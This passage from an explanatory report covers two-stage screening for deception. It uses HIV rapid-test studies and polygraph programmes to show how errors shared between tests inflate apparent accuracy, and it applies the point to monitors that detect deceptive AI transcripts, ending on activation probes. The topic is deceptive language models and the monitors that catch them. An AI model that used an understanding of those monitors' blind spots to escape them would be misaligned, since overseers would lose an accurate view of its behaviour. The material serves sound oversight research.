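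Each country collected blood samples from people who came for routine HIV testing. A laboratory ran two reference tests on every sample and kept only the samples that were negative on both. It then ran 4 to 13 candidate products on the remaining 100 to 302 samples per country. The laboratory tried two production batches of each product, and a positive result on either batch counted as a false positive. No product could be both a reference test and a candidate.

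In nine of the 14 countries, at least one sample gave a false positive on two or more products. Twelve of the countries already diagnosed HIV with rapid tests, and 11 of these changed at least one product after the study. Six replaced the first test in the sequence. Shared errors were only one reason for the changes, since the countries also considered price, shelf life and ease of use.

The results varied greatly between countries. One product had a false positive rate of 0.5% in one country and 7.5% in another, a difference too large to attribute to chance in samples of about 200. Three pairs of products shared false positives in Mali but not in Zambia. Accrombessi and colleagues conclude that a country cannot rely on its neighbours' results. The evidence that shared errors vary by country is weaker because the counts are small. If two tests wrongly flag the same 0.5% of uninfected people,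 a study of 200 samples has a 37% chance of finding no shared false positives. Some of these differences between countries may therefore be due to chance, in which case pooled results would be more informative for a country than its own study.

A sample of 100 can be too small to show whether two tests share a weakness. In *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026) report that a laboratory in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ran eight HIV rapid tests on 100 negative samples. Four tests gave no false positives. One gave four, and another gave only one, on one of the same four samples. For that pair φ is 0.49, the highest value that their false positive rates allow, but it rests on a single shared error. Across all pairs in which both tests gave false positives, chance alone would produce about 0.2 shared false positives, so finding one is not strong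 evidence of a common weakness.

Cameroon built a three-test sequence from the results, starting with products that had given no false positives. Its working group chose OraQuick for the third position because of its reputation for high specificity. OraQuick was not among the eight products in the study, so the study did not measure how often it errs on the same cases as the other tests.

The laboratory's choice of negative samples may also have hidden some overlap. Of 172 people who gave blood, it excluded 25 whose samples were positive or inconclusive on either reference test. Many of them presumably had HIV, but the rule also removed any uninfected person who had a false positive or inconclusive result on a reference test. Such people may be more likely than most to get false positives on two rapid tests. Kosack and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they kept the doubtful samples.

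### How many honest cases are enough?

Suppose a developer runs both tests on 300 honest transcripts and finds none that fails both. The true joint false positive rate could still be 1%, since at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no shared errors about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when none of *n* cases shows an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

In the running example of 100,000 transcripts, if 1% of honest transcripts failed both tests, there would be 999 such transcripts and the PPV would be 7.5%, instead of the 24.5% expected under independence. Finding no joint errors in 300 cases is compatible with either PPV.

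The developer can run the screen on honest transcripts until it has flagged 200 of them, then give only those 200 the confirmatory test. Transcripts that pass the screen don't need the second test because they cannot be shared false positives. If the screen has a false positive rate of 5%, this takes about 4,000 transcripts. If the screen costs 1 cent per transcript and the confirmatory test 50 cents, the study costs $140, compared with $2,040 for running both tests on all 4,000.

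The confirmatory test should flag about 10 of the 200 if errors are independent, and about 29 if φ is 0.1. The next table shows what the developer could conclude from these results and from a worse one. The PPV column treats the other error rates as exact.

| Screen's false positives that the confirmatory test flags (of 200) | Second-stage false positive rate, 95% interval | φ, 95% interval | PPV |
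|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% | −0.02 to 0.04 | 15% to 37% |
| 29 | 10.3% to 20.0% | 0.06 to 0.16 | 7.5% to 13.6% |
| 67 | 27% to 40% | 0.24 to 0.37 | 3.9% to 5.6% |

Two hundred cases are enough to distinguish independent errors from errors correlated at a φ of 0.1, but they leave the PPV uncertain by a factor of about two. To calculate φ directly, the developer also needs to give the confirmatory test to some honest transcripts that passed the screen.

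The false positives used to measure how often the second test repeats the first test's errors have to come from whichever test will go first, because the rate depends on the order. In Kosack and colleagues' samples, the HIV test Vikia repeated 37% of the false positives from another HIV test, Determine, but Determine repeated 75% of Vikia's. φ is the same in both orders, so it doesn't show this difference.

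Small denominators can mislead here too. Stat-Pak and SD Bioline were the only pair in that study with no shared false positives. If Stat-Pak went first, this result would rest on only ten false positives, none of which SD Bioline repeated. SD Bioline's true false-positive rate at the second stage could still be as high as 26%.

### What ordinary cases reveal

A programme that is already running has plenty of cases whose true status nobody knows. These are still useful, because they put an upper limit on PPV. The share of all cases that both tests flag is

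share flagged by both = *p* × joint sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × joint false positive rate

where *p* is the base rate. The PPV of the pair is the part of this share that comes from deceptive cases:

PPV = *p* × joint sensitivity / share flagged by both

The joint sensitivity cannot exceed one, so

PPV ≤ *p* / share flagged by both

A programme cannot have more true findings than there are deceptive transcripts. At a φ of 0.1 among honest transcripts, both tests flag 805 of the 100,000 transcripts in the running example, or 0.805%. With a base rate of 0.1%, the PPV can be at most 0.1/0.805, or 12.4%. The actual PPV is 10.1%, because the pair catches only 81 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. The developer can calculate the 12.4% ceiling without reading any transcripts, and it rules out the 24.5% PPV expected if the tests erred independently.

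The ceiling is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it. If the developer knows only that between 0.05% and 0.5% of transcripts are deceptive, the ceiling lies between 6% and 62%. Using the highest plausible base rate is the safe choice, but the resulting ceiling may be too loose to be useful.

An official can also use the formula in reverse to check a claim about PPV. Suppose a vendor says half of the 805 transcripts flagged by both tests are deceptive. Anyone who accepts this claim must also accept that at least 403 of the 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, four times the assumed number.

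### Why agreement between two tests is not enough

The tests' results alone, on ordinary cases, can't establish how accurate the tests are or how often they err together. Two tests may agree often because both are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. The table describes two situations that produce exactly the same results. In both, each test catches 90% of deceptive transcripts, and the tests' errors on deceptive transcripts are independent.

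| | Rare lies, correlated errors | Commoner lies, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts (of 100,000) | 100 | 753 |
| Each test's false positive rate | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| φ among honest transcripts | 0.1 | 0 |
| Transcripts that each test flags | 5,085 | 5,085 |
| Transcripts that both tests flag | 805 | 805 |
| PPV of the pair | 10% | 76% |

A developer who sees only the counts cannot tell which column is correct. A developer who assumes the tests err independently will choose the right-hand column and believe that three-quarters of the cases that both tests flag are lies, when the true proportion might be a tenth. They will also underestimate each test's false positive rate.

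Shared errors are hard to measure because there are more unknowns than measurements. Two yes/no tests sort cases into four groups, whose shares must add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are free to vary. Even with independent errors, there are five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two false positive rates. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* points out that no amount of data can then determine a unique answer. Allowing errors to correlate adds two more unknowns, one correlation among honest cases and another among deceptive ones, for a total of seven.

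Statisticians handle this problem with latent class models, which treat each case's true status as unknown and estimate it along with the error rates. *Two imperfect tests*, a chapter of an online guide to these models, explains that the analyst has to supply the missing information as prior distributions, which specify how plausible each possible value of an unknown is before the data are considered. In its worked example, two tests disagreed on only 11 of 262 individuals. Even with strong prior information about one test, the 95% interval for the covariance between the tests among healthy individuals ran from 0.001 to 0.077. The upper end is as large as the other test's estimated false positive rate.

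Three tests have eight possible combinations of results. The shares of cases in each combination sum to one, so seven of them are free to vary. If all three tests err independently, there are also seven unknowns, and the analyst can usually solve for them. Any correlation adds unknowns, leaving too few shares to solve for them all. Four tests give 15 free shares and nine unknowns under independence, which in principle leaves enough spare data to check whether the independence assumption holds.

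Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, used simulated data to evaluate three standard checks for correlation between tests. They simulated results for four tests, two of which were correlated among people with the disease, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, base rate, accuracy and correlation. They then fitted a model that assumed independence and used the checks to look for the correlated pair. The checks identified that pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests, which were independent, in 50% to 65% of the datasets. The model also overestimated the correlated tests' sensitivities, typically by about nine percentage points.

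Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that tests with related errors often agree, so a model that assumes independent errors treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The model can then underestimate the accuracy of a better test with unrelated errors because that test disagrees with the others.

Another way to get more information is the Hui-Walter method, which adds a second population with a different base rate. Each population supplies three free shares, so two populations supply six, matching the six unknowns: two base rates and four error rates. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent, so it cannot be used to check for independence. Adding more populations does not solve this problem. Each is a mixture of the same honest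 and deceptive groups in different proportions, and many different pairs of groups could produce those mixtures.

A population with a known base rate is much more useful. The simplest example is a set of cases known to be honest, where the base rate of deception is zero. The two tests' results on these cases give three independent proportions, which are enough to estimate the three unknowns, namely each test's false positive rate and the correlation between their false positives.

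If a screener cannot obtain such cases, measurements from similar pairs of tests can suggest plausible values. Schoneberg and colleagues found few studies that had measured the correlation in cases of known status. The errors of two blood tests for a parasite in pigs had a correlation of 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones. A search for worms in stool samples and a blood test for the same infection detect quite different things, but their errors were still correlated, at 0.18 among the infected and 0.17 among the uninfected.

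Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlation between tests even when an analyst is unsure it exists. In their simulations, doing so reduced precision only slightly, while wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. But they simulated five tests and a disease that half the people had. With two tests and very rare lies, the estimates would depend mostly on the prior distributions. A screener in that position should calculate the PPV for several values of φ and report the range.

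### The liars nobody looks for

Missed liars are harder to count than false alarms, because screeners usually investigate only the cases that their tests flag. This causes verification bias, an error in a test's estimated accuracy that arises when the test's result affects who gets a full investigation.

Suppose the developer in the running example investigates only transcripts that both tests flag. The investigation records 81 deceptive transcripts and misses the other 19. Because both tests flagged all 81, each test appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 90%.

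Investigating every transcript that fails either test is better, but it still leaves out deceptive transcripts that pass both. The more the two tests' misses overlap, the more this approach overestimates how well each test detects deception.

| φ among deceptive transcripts | Deceptive transcripts that pass both tests (of 100) | Apparent sensitivity of each test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95.2% |
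| 1 | 10 | 100% |

The records also understate the overlap, because they include no liars who passed both tests. Any correlation calculated from them will be zero or negative, so the tests will seem to make up for each other's failures even when they miss the same liars. In the first row of the table, the tests err independently, but the recorded cases give a φ of −0.10.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) gives a real example from breast cancer screening. In a trial of two tests, both missed the same 81 of 335 cancers, and these were not found during the usual year of follow-up. The researchers found them only because they had planned a longer follow-up. Otherwise, they would have counted 254 cancers and overestimated each test's sensitivity by almost a third.

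The bias can even make the worse test look better. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* gives an example in which 43 people with the disease score above one test's threshold. Only 23 of them score high enough to be sent for the definitive test, so the researchers see 23 successes. Everyone the competing test flags gets the definitive test, so all its successes count. Polygraph studies that accept only confessions as proof of guilt have a related weakness.

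The remedy is to take a random sample of the cases that pass the screen, give them the confirmatory test, and investigate them fully whatever the result. The analyst then weights each case by the number of cases it represents. Kosack and colleagues weighted their HIV samples this way. Only 17% of the 14,015 people who came to the clinics tested positive there, but the researchers had deliberately collected about as many positive samples as negative, so they gave each negative sample more weight to restore the original proportions.

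Where lies are very rare, a simple random sample has to be enormous. In the running example, 94,915 transcripts pass the screen, and ten of them are deceptive. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of the ten. The developer could then conclude only that fewer than about 285 deceptive transcripts had passed, so the screen's sensitivity might be as low as 24%. If the sample contained one, that transcript would represent 95, and the estimated sensitivity would be 49%.

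The analyst can sample more efficiently by drawing more heavily on some transcripts, such as those that scored just below the screen's threshold or that the confirmatory test flags. This works as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that the analyst can weight the results. A few hundred transcripts are enough to estimate the confirmatory test's false positive rate among honest cases that passed the screen. To estimate sensitivity, most screeners will also need known lies from another source.

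### Test the whole sequence on new cases

A screener who compares many pairs of tests and picks the pair with the least overlap in errors should expect more overlap on new cases, because the low result is partly luck. Cameroon's eight products, for example, form 28 pairs, and most of those pairs would have shown no shared errors in 100 samples even if their errors were moderately correlated. The screener should therefore measure the overlap again on cases that were not used to choose the tests or set their thresholds.

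The people who will use the procedure should run all of it on these new cases. The WHO recommends that a country run a small pilot of the full sequence of HIV tests it has chosen before using it nationally. It also recommends that, before anyone diagnosed with HIV starts treatment, a different health worker retest them, ideally at a different site.

*HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa* compared the diagnoses that six testing sites had given to 2,786 people with results from a reference laboratory in Belgium. The sites had wrongly diagnosed HIV in 16 people and missed it in eight. When the researchers repeated the sites' own test sequence on 13 of the false positive samples, eight were false positives again. A laboratory comparison of products can detect repeatable errors like these. The other five false positives did not recur, and when the researchers retested six of the missed infections,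 all six came out positive. Many of the errors that did not recur were probably caused by mistakes in running the tests or recording the results, which a laboratory comparison of products would not have revealed.

### What to publish

Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish full tables of the tests' joint results, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. These tables can be compact, as their stool-test data show. The 95% intervals here are calculated from the published counts.

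| Result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 8 | 63 |
| Positive on the first only | 1 | 66 |
| Positive on the second only | 0 | 48 |
| Negative on both tests | 1 | 1,122 |
| Share positive on both | 80% (49% to 94%) | 4.8% (3.8% to 6.2%) |
| Share of first positives that the second test repeats | 89% (57% to 98%) | 49% (40% to 57%) |

A report on a pair of lie tests should give the same eight counts for deceptive and honest cases, with intervals, and state the thresholds used. It should also say which cases the researchers excluded, how they knew which cases were honest, and how they chose which to investigate. If they investigated only a sample of the cases that passed the screen, it should give the sampling rates.

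A reader can use the counts to calculate both tests' error rates, φ in each group, and the PPV for any base rate. For example, if the two stool tests were used in a population where one person in 1,000 had cancer, the PPV would be about 1.6%, instead of the 11% in this study.

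## Two-stage testing in polygraph screening programmes

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. In the common comparison-question format, the examiner asks relevant questions, such as whether the examinee has spied, and comparison questions about minor misdeeds. Stronger reactions to the relevant questions count as a sign of deception. US security agencies that test their staff this way usually follow a failed test with an interview, another polygraph test or an investigation, so they already screen roughly in series.

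### Investigation as the second stage

When the National Research Council reviewed polygraph screening programmes in 2003, agencies did not normally look further at people who had passed. Many agencies, including the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had a policy of not penalising people who failed unless definitive information confirmed the result. In effect, the polygraph was the screen and a detailed investigation was the confirmatory test.

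Because investigations are expensive, the council considered adding another test. A test given after the polygraph would clear many loyal employees without an investigation, while one given first would raise the base rate among those who went on to take the polygraph. But no known test was accurate enough for the middle stage, and the council found no research on whether the polygraph works better early or late in a series.

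The National Research Council warned that any dependence between tests would limit the gain from combining them. At least one agency was already giving a second, somewhat different type of polygraph test to people who failed the first. To validate such a combination, researchers need independent tests and a sample that represents the people an agency will screen. According to the council, the mock-crime experiments used to assess screening polygraphs rarely met this standard. It concluded that serial protocols had "not been seriously investigated".

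The council also could not find a written standard, at the Energy Department or elsewhere, for combining a polygraph result with other evidence. It repeatedly asked the Energy Department for the manual that was supposed to contain one. Officials first said the manual was restricted, then said they were still preparing it.

The council learned that at the Energy Department, further investigation almost always cleared a person who had failed the polygraph, unless that person had made an admission during the examination. The second stage therefore depended heavily on confession. Few loyal employees will confess to spying, so relying on confession removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears spies who keep denying it. For example, if 8 of 10 spies failed the polygraph and two of those 8 confessed, the whole procedure might catch only those two.

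### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

The National Research Council calls a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most liars and "friendly" if it lets nearly everyone pass. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.80. A suspicious threshold that catches 8 of the spies also flags at least 3,616 loyal employees. An agency would have to investigate all of them or leave them under suspicion. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster reported that the CIA once left several hundred polygraph cases unresolved, in practice suspending the officers concerned, sometimes for years.

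Agencies seem to have avoided this by choosing thresholds that flag few people. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, 290 people, or 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After the FBI arrested one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying in 2001, it tested about 700 staff. Its director said results remained unresolved for fewer than 1% of them.

When spies are very rare, nearly everyone who fails a polygraph test is loyal, so the share who fail is almost the same as the false positive rate. The council used this to work out how many spies such programmes could catch.

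| Accuracy index of the polygraph | Spies caught if 3% of examinees fail | Spies caught if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

Even in the best case, most spies pass and never reach the second stage.

The council found that many officials nevertheless regarded anyone who passed as cleared. If a test flags 1% of examinees and catches 13% of spies, a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,140. The council worried that agencies would relax other precautions because of such results. It accepted that a friendly threshold might deter some people from spying or prompt admissions, but it found little research on deterrence.

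The Webster commission also recommended testing only the staff who posed the greatest risk, saying this would minimise the risk of false positives. The council pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but not the chance that a particular loyal employee who is tested will fail.

### Three chances to catch a spy

Agencies repeat these tests over an employee's career. The council thought that if Hanssen had taken three during 15 years of spying, he would probably have avoided detection until he had done considerable damage. Failing any one of them would have prompted an investigation, so the repeated tests follow the parallel rule, and their value depends on how often they all miss the same person.

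The next table is a hypothetical calculation using the council's sensitivities for a programme in which 1% of examinees fail. If the tests err independently, a spy's chance of passing all three is the cube of the chance of passing one. If their errors are fully correlated, a spy who passes one test will pass all three.

| Accuracy index | Caught by one test | Caught by at least one of three, independent errors | The same, fully correlated errors |
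|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 34% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 20% | 7% |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns. Suppose that a quarter of spies react strongly to accusation and have a 40% chance of failing each test, while the others stay calm and have a 4% chance. The average chance of failing a single test is still 13%, and three tests catch 28% of spies. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement over a single test comes from the nervous quarter, and a calm spy has an 88% chance of passing all three.

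Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. That he passed both is little evidence of whether the tests' errors are correlated. If each test catches only 13% of spies, 76% of spies would pass two tests even if the errors were independent.

### Successive hurdles

Polygraph examiners call their version of two-stage screening "successive hurdles". In *A Focused Polygraph Technique for PCSOT and Law Enforcement Screening Programs*, Handler, Nelson and Blalock (2008) trace it to Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen's 1955 paper on base rates and psychological tests. In *Principles of Multiple-Issue Polygraph Screening*, Krapohl and Stern (2003) applied it to job applicants, convicted sex offenders and counterintelligence.

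Krapohl and Stern's procedure starts with a broad test that covers several kinds of wrongdoing. This test must be sensitive to deception, even if some truthful people fail it. People who pass are not tested further. The examiner talks to those who fail and then tests them again with narrower questions, preferably using a different technique. Krapohl and Stern say that changing the technique makes the second test less likely to repeat the first test's errors. It also makes it harder for examinees to hide countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to distort the results.

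Changing the technique between stages is the right principle for the series rule, but the method also requires a highly sensitive first test. The council found that programmes use friendly thresholds in practice, and a first test that only 1% of people fail is not sensitive enough.

### The Test for Espionage and Sabotage

In the 1990s, the Defense Department's polygraph school developed the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES), a more sensitive screening test. The department's existing format covered four subjects in one series of questions: espionage, sabotage, disclosure of secrets and unauthorised contact with foreigners. The TES splits them into two shorter sub-tests of two subjects each, on the theory that people react more strongly when they have fewer things to think about.

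The TES also standardises the comparison questions by using the "directed-lie" method, in which the examiner openly tells the examinee to answer falsely, for instance by denying ever having broken a minor traffic law. In the older "probable-lie" method, the examiner manoeuvres the examinee into denying something that almost everyone has done.

The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *A Comparison of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates* (1995) tested the TES against two versions of the older format. People living near an army base in Alabama took part, and about a third of them first acted out a crime, such as stealing or shredding a classified document. Eighteen government examiners, who did not know who was guilty, ran the tests, and the main analysis included results from 277 people.

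| Format | Guilty people who failed | Innocent people who passed, main analysis | Innocent people who passed, with exclusions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| TES | 83% | 89% | 81% |
| Older format, directed-lie questions | 59% | 95% | 91% |
| Older format, probable-lie questions | 56% | 95% | 95% |

These percentages leave out inconclusive results. The main analysis also excluded eight innocent people who failed but gave the examiner an explanation that two other examiners thought accounted for their reactions. The last column includes them. Excluding them makes the test look more accurate than it is, because an examiner in a real programme doesn't know who is innocent, and a spy can also offer an innocent explanation.

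With those eight restored, the TES catches more liars than the older probable-lie format but wrongly flags about four times as many innocent people. If 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, the TES would have a PPV of about 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the probable-lie format. The TES could still be the better first test, provided that the next test clears the additional false alarms.

The two sub-tests of the TES follow the parallel rule, because failing either one counts as failing the whole examination. In the experiment, examinees who failed the first sub-test did not take the second. The examiner instead confronted them, and guilty participants had instructions to confess at that point. To use the TES as part of successive hurdles, an agency therefore has to add a separate confirmatory test.

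Replications have given similar results. Handler and colleagues summarise one in which the TES correctly identified 98% of innocent people and 83% of guilty ones. In another, the figures were 85% and 78%. None of these figures shows how innocent people who fail the TES would do on a different test.

### Choosing the narrower questions

A narrower second test can also miss liars if it covers the wrong topic. Of 32 guilty people in the 1995 experiment who had failed one of the older formats, only 59% reacted most strongly to the question about what they had done. Of the eight who had acted out espionage, only one reacted most strongly to the espionage question, and most reacted more to the question about disclosing secrets.

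An examiner who followed up the strongest reaction would have asked these people about disclosure. A spy who could truthfully deny the particular disclosure they were asked about might then pass. Handler and colleagues conclude that screening tests can alert an examiner to deception but cannot reliably identify which question the examinee answered falsely. They therefore recommend judging the test as a whole. This suggests that a follow-up test should cover every subject from the screen, which gives up some of the advantage of narrowing the questions.

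The size of that advantage is uncertain. A 1989 Defense Department study by Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and Steven Barger found no significant difference in accuracy between tests of single and multiple subjects. Guilty people had inconclusive results more often on the multiple-subject test (28%) than on the single-subject tests (10.5%). But the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute questioned whether the comparison was fair. Examiners were supposed to introduce each single-subject test separately, but recordings showed that they had left too little time between tests to do so, so examinees may have been thinking about all the subjects throughout.

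### Same person, same sensors

A second polygraph test with a new question format may repeat the errors of the first, because the examinee is the same, the sensors are usually the same, and both tests measure bodily arousal. Nelson and Turner, themselves members of the polygraph profession, acknowledge this problem in *Bayesian Probabilities of Deception and Truth-telling for Single and Repeated Polygraph Examinations*. They say that following one polygraph test with another leaves both stages open to similar errors, and that ideally the second stage would use a different type of test, with different instruments and methods of analysis.

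Whether a second test clears an innocent person who failed the first depends on what caused the first failure. Some innocent people fail because they misunderstood a question or because a comparison question meant little to them. Rewording the questions or changing the comparison method may prevent these errors in the second test. Fear of a false accusation is harder to remove, and someone who has just failed a test has more reason to feel it.

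Innocent people's explanations in the 1995 experiment suggest another lasting cause of error. Of the 11 who failed the TES, five had personal concerns that made a relevant question important to them for reasons other than guilt. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute itself says that polygraph tests "detect neither deception nor guilt", only how strongly someone reacts to different questions. An employee with a relative abroad, for example, may react to any question about foreign contacts, whatever the format. Unrecorded features like this make two tests' errors correlate.

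Talking through the concern before the second test might help, and Krapohl and Stern include this discussion in their procedure. The institute listed the discussion's effect as a question for future research.

The examiner can also carry an error from one test to the next. In the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2018), Krapohl and Donnie Dutton report that people who score polygraph charts are influenced by their expectations about a case. An examiner who knows that someone has already failed would probably expect another failure. On quality control, the National Research Council says that examiners who see earlier verdicts before giving their own will agree more often, but that the final decision will probably be less accurate. A second examiner should therefore score the new charts without knowing the first result.

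The concealed information test is a polygraph technique that changes the likely cause of error. The examiner asks about a detail that only a guilty person would know, such as which of several documents is missing, and includes plausible wrong answers. An innocent person who is afraid of the test has no reason to react more to the right answer than to the others, so fear should cause fewer shared false positives, even though the sensors are the same. However, the technique needs a known event with secret details. General screening for unknown offences rarely provides one, so agencies could use this test only after other evidence had pointed to something specific.

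### Evidence from repeated tests

In a 1989 study by Barland and colleagues, examiners applied the series rule to two runs of a polygraph test. If someone failed the first test, the examiner tried to obtain a confession. If that did not work, the examiner tested the person again, and a pass on the second test replaced the first result. This procedure, designed to resemble field practice, correctly cleared 97% of innocent people but identified only 34% of guilty ones.

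Some of those guilty people had failed the first test and passed the second. The Department of Defense Polygraph Institute plausibly suggests that the relevant questions may have mattered less to them once an examiner had confronted them, and people react less to questions that matter less to them. If so, the first result changed how well the second test worked, and multiplying two sensitivities from separate studies would overestimate how many liars the two tests together catch. The study has other problems, though, including questions about crimes "against the United States", which participants in a mock crime had not committed.

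Yankee and Grimsley (2000), in *Test and Retest Accuracy of a Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Test*, came closer to measuring correlated errors. One examiner gave 72 students the same test on two consecutive days, after half of them had stolen a watch as part of the experiment. One of the 36 innocent students failed on the second day, but none failed on the first, so the study could not measure how often innocent people who fail a first test also fail a second.

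Among the 36 guilty students, 20 failed the first test and 16 failed the second. If the results were independent, about nine would have failed both, but the totals are compatible with any number from 0 to 16. Researchers would need each student's pair of results to calculate φ. They would also need a much larger innocent group to calculate φ for innocent people, which matters most for false alarms. If 19% of innocent people failed the first test, as with the TES when the excluded cases are restored, researchers would need about 1,100 innocent volunteers to find 200 who failed.

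Without such a measurement, calculations for repeated polygraphs rely on an assumption about how the tests' errors are related. Nelson and Turner used average accuracy figures from a 2011 American Polygraph Association review, in which 81% of deceptive people and 14.4% of truthful people failed. They applied these figures to 1,000 people, half of them guilty. Of the people who fail the first test, 84.9% are guilty (the PPV). If they all take a second test and the tests err independently, the PPV for those who fail both is 96.8%.

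They state the assumption and add in a footnote that independence between repeated tests "has not been fully investigated". The next table uses their error rates to show how much the results depend on this assumption. It counts an inconclusive result as not failing and varies φ only among truthful people.

| φ among truthful people | Share of first false positives that fail again | PPV of two failures, half the examinees guilty | PPV of two failures, 1 in 1,000 guilty |
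|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 97% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 92% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 89% | 0.8% |

A second failed test is informative for criminal suspects even if φ is 0.5. Among employees, however, the PPV is about 0.6% after one failed test, and a second failure raises it by only about a quarter of a percentage point if φ is 0.5.

The second test also clears some guilty people. In the group where half the people are guilty, Nelson and Turner calculate that 85 people would fail the first test and pass the second, and 34 of them would be guilty. They suggest deciding before testing begins whether a finding requires two matching results, because the first result may otherwise influence which rule the examiner applies.

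### A different meaning of "two-stage"

One line of polygraph research uses "two-stage" to mean scoring the same charts in two ways, rather than giving a second test. *Exploration of a Two-Stage Approach*, by Stuart Senter and Andrew Dollins, uses the term this way. It appeared in the same issue of the journal *Polygraph* as the paper by Handler and colleagues.

The first rule adds up the scores for all the questions. A total of −6 or lower means deception, +6 or higher means truthfulness, and anything in between is inconclusive. Only inconclusive cases go to the second rule, which also counts a score of −3 or lower on any single relevant question as deception. Senter and Dollins tested this order and its reverse on 1,420 scorings of charts from laboratory studies and criminal cases. On average, two stages produced 8 percentage points more correct decisions than one, 10.4 points fewer inconclusive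 results and 2.4 points more errors.

The average does not show an increase in false positives that is important for screening. In the criminal cases, adding the second rule to the first raised the share of deceptive people correctly identified from 71% to 85%, but it also raised the share of truthful people wrongly called deceptive from 5.5% to 19%. The second stage never reconsiders people the first stage called deceptive, so it can add false positives but cannot remove them. This is useful for resolving unclear charts in a criminal investigation, but it is the opposite of what a confirmatory test should do.

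### Confessions as proof of guilt

In laboratory studies, researchers know who is guilty because they assign the roles, but an innocent volunteer has much less to fear than an employee who might lose a career. These studies may therefore underestimate both the rate of false positives and how often the same innocent person fails both tests. In field studies the stakes are real, but researchers need another way to establish who is guilty, and they have often relied on confessions.

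William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, has long argued that relying on confessions to confirm guilt in accuracy studies hides the polygraph's errors. Confessions usually come when an examiner interrogates someone who has just failed the test. Suppose that 100 guilty suspects take a test, 70 fail and 35 of those confess. The 30 who pass are not interrogated. A researcher who includes only suspects who confessed will find 35 guilty people, all of whom failed, and may report a sensitivity of 100% instead of 70%.

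False positives disappear in a similar way. A study can count a suspect as innocent if somebody else confesses. But if an innocent suspect fails first, the examiner may stop looking for the real culprit, who then never confesses, so the case stays unresolved and does not enter the study. Asking new examiners to score the charts without knowing the outcome doesn't solve this, because the selection has already removed most of the charts that led to wrong results.

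Using confessions to check the accuracy of two tests would hide errors the tests share, just as it hides the errors of a single test. An innocent person who fails both tests will not confess, so the case will look unresolved rather than like a false positive.

Polygraph researchers have replied that cases confirmed by confession are not unusually easy to judge. In 2002 Krapohl and two colleagues compared them with cases confirmed by other evidence and found no sign that confessions inflated accuracy estimates. This addresses the worry that people who confess produce especially clear charts, but it cannot account for liars who passed and whom no later evidence exposed. The National Research Council judged that the available field studies probably overestimate accuracy in practice.

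### Changes in federal practice

In 2006, the Energy Department stopped routinely giving polygraph tests to people it had no specific reason to test. Under the new rules, officials first review security files and other records, and they use the polygraph mainly when that review raises a concern, such as an unexplained foreign connection. The rules kept some random testing as a deterrent.

The council suggested placing another screen before the polygraph. Suppose that a records review flags employees with foreign connections, and that 1 in 50 of them is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all employees. If a polygraph catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of honest people, 9% of the people it flags after the review would be spies, compared with 0.5% if every employee were tested. This assumes that the polygraph wrongly flags loyal employees with foreign connections at the same rate as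 everyone else. If those connections also make them nervous about the questions and double the rate to 32%, the share of spies among those flagged falls from 9% to 5%.

In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI used polygraphs to look for employees who had leaked information to the press. A search for the source of a particular leak resembles a criminal investigation more than general screening, because investigators know what happened and may know who had access. If one of 20 people with access was responsible, a failed test on the same polygraph would have a PPV of 21%. A second failure would raise the PPV to 57% if the two tests' errors were independent, but only to 34% if their errors were correlated among innocent people with φ = 0.3.

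## Which mistakes activation probes and behavioural checks share

An activation probe measures a model's internal state, and a behavioural check examines its words and actions, so the two seem less likely to make the same errors than two polygraph sessions. Researchers have measured how well each method works alone and found several things that mislead one or the other. They know much less about which honest outputs both methods flag as deceptive.

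### How an activation probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers per token, called activations. To build a probe, a developer collects texts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on them and records the activations at chosen layers and tokens. In the simplest design, a linear probe, the developer then fits a weight for each number:

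score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

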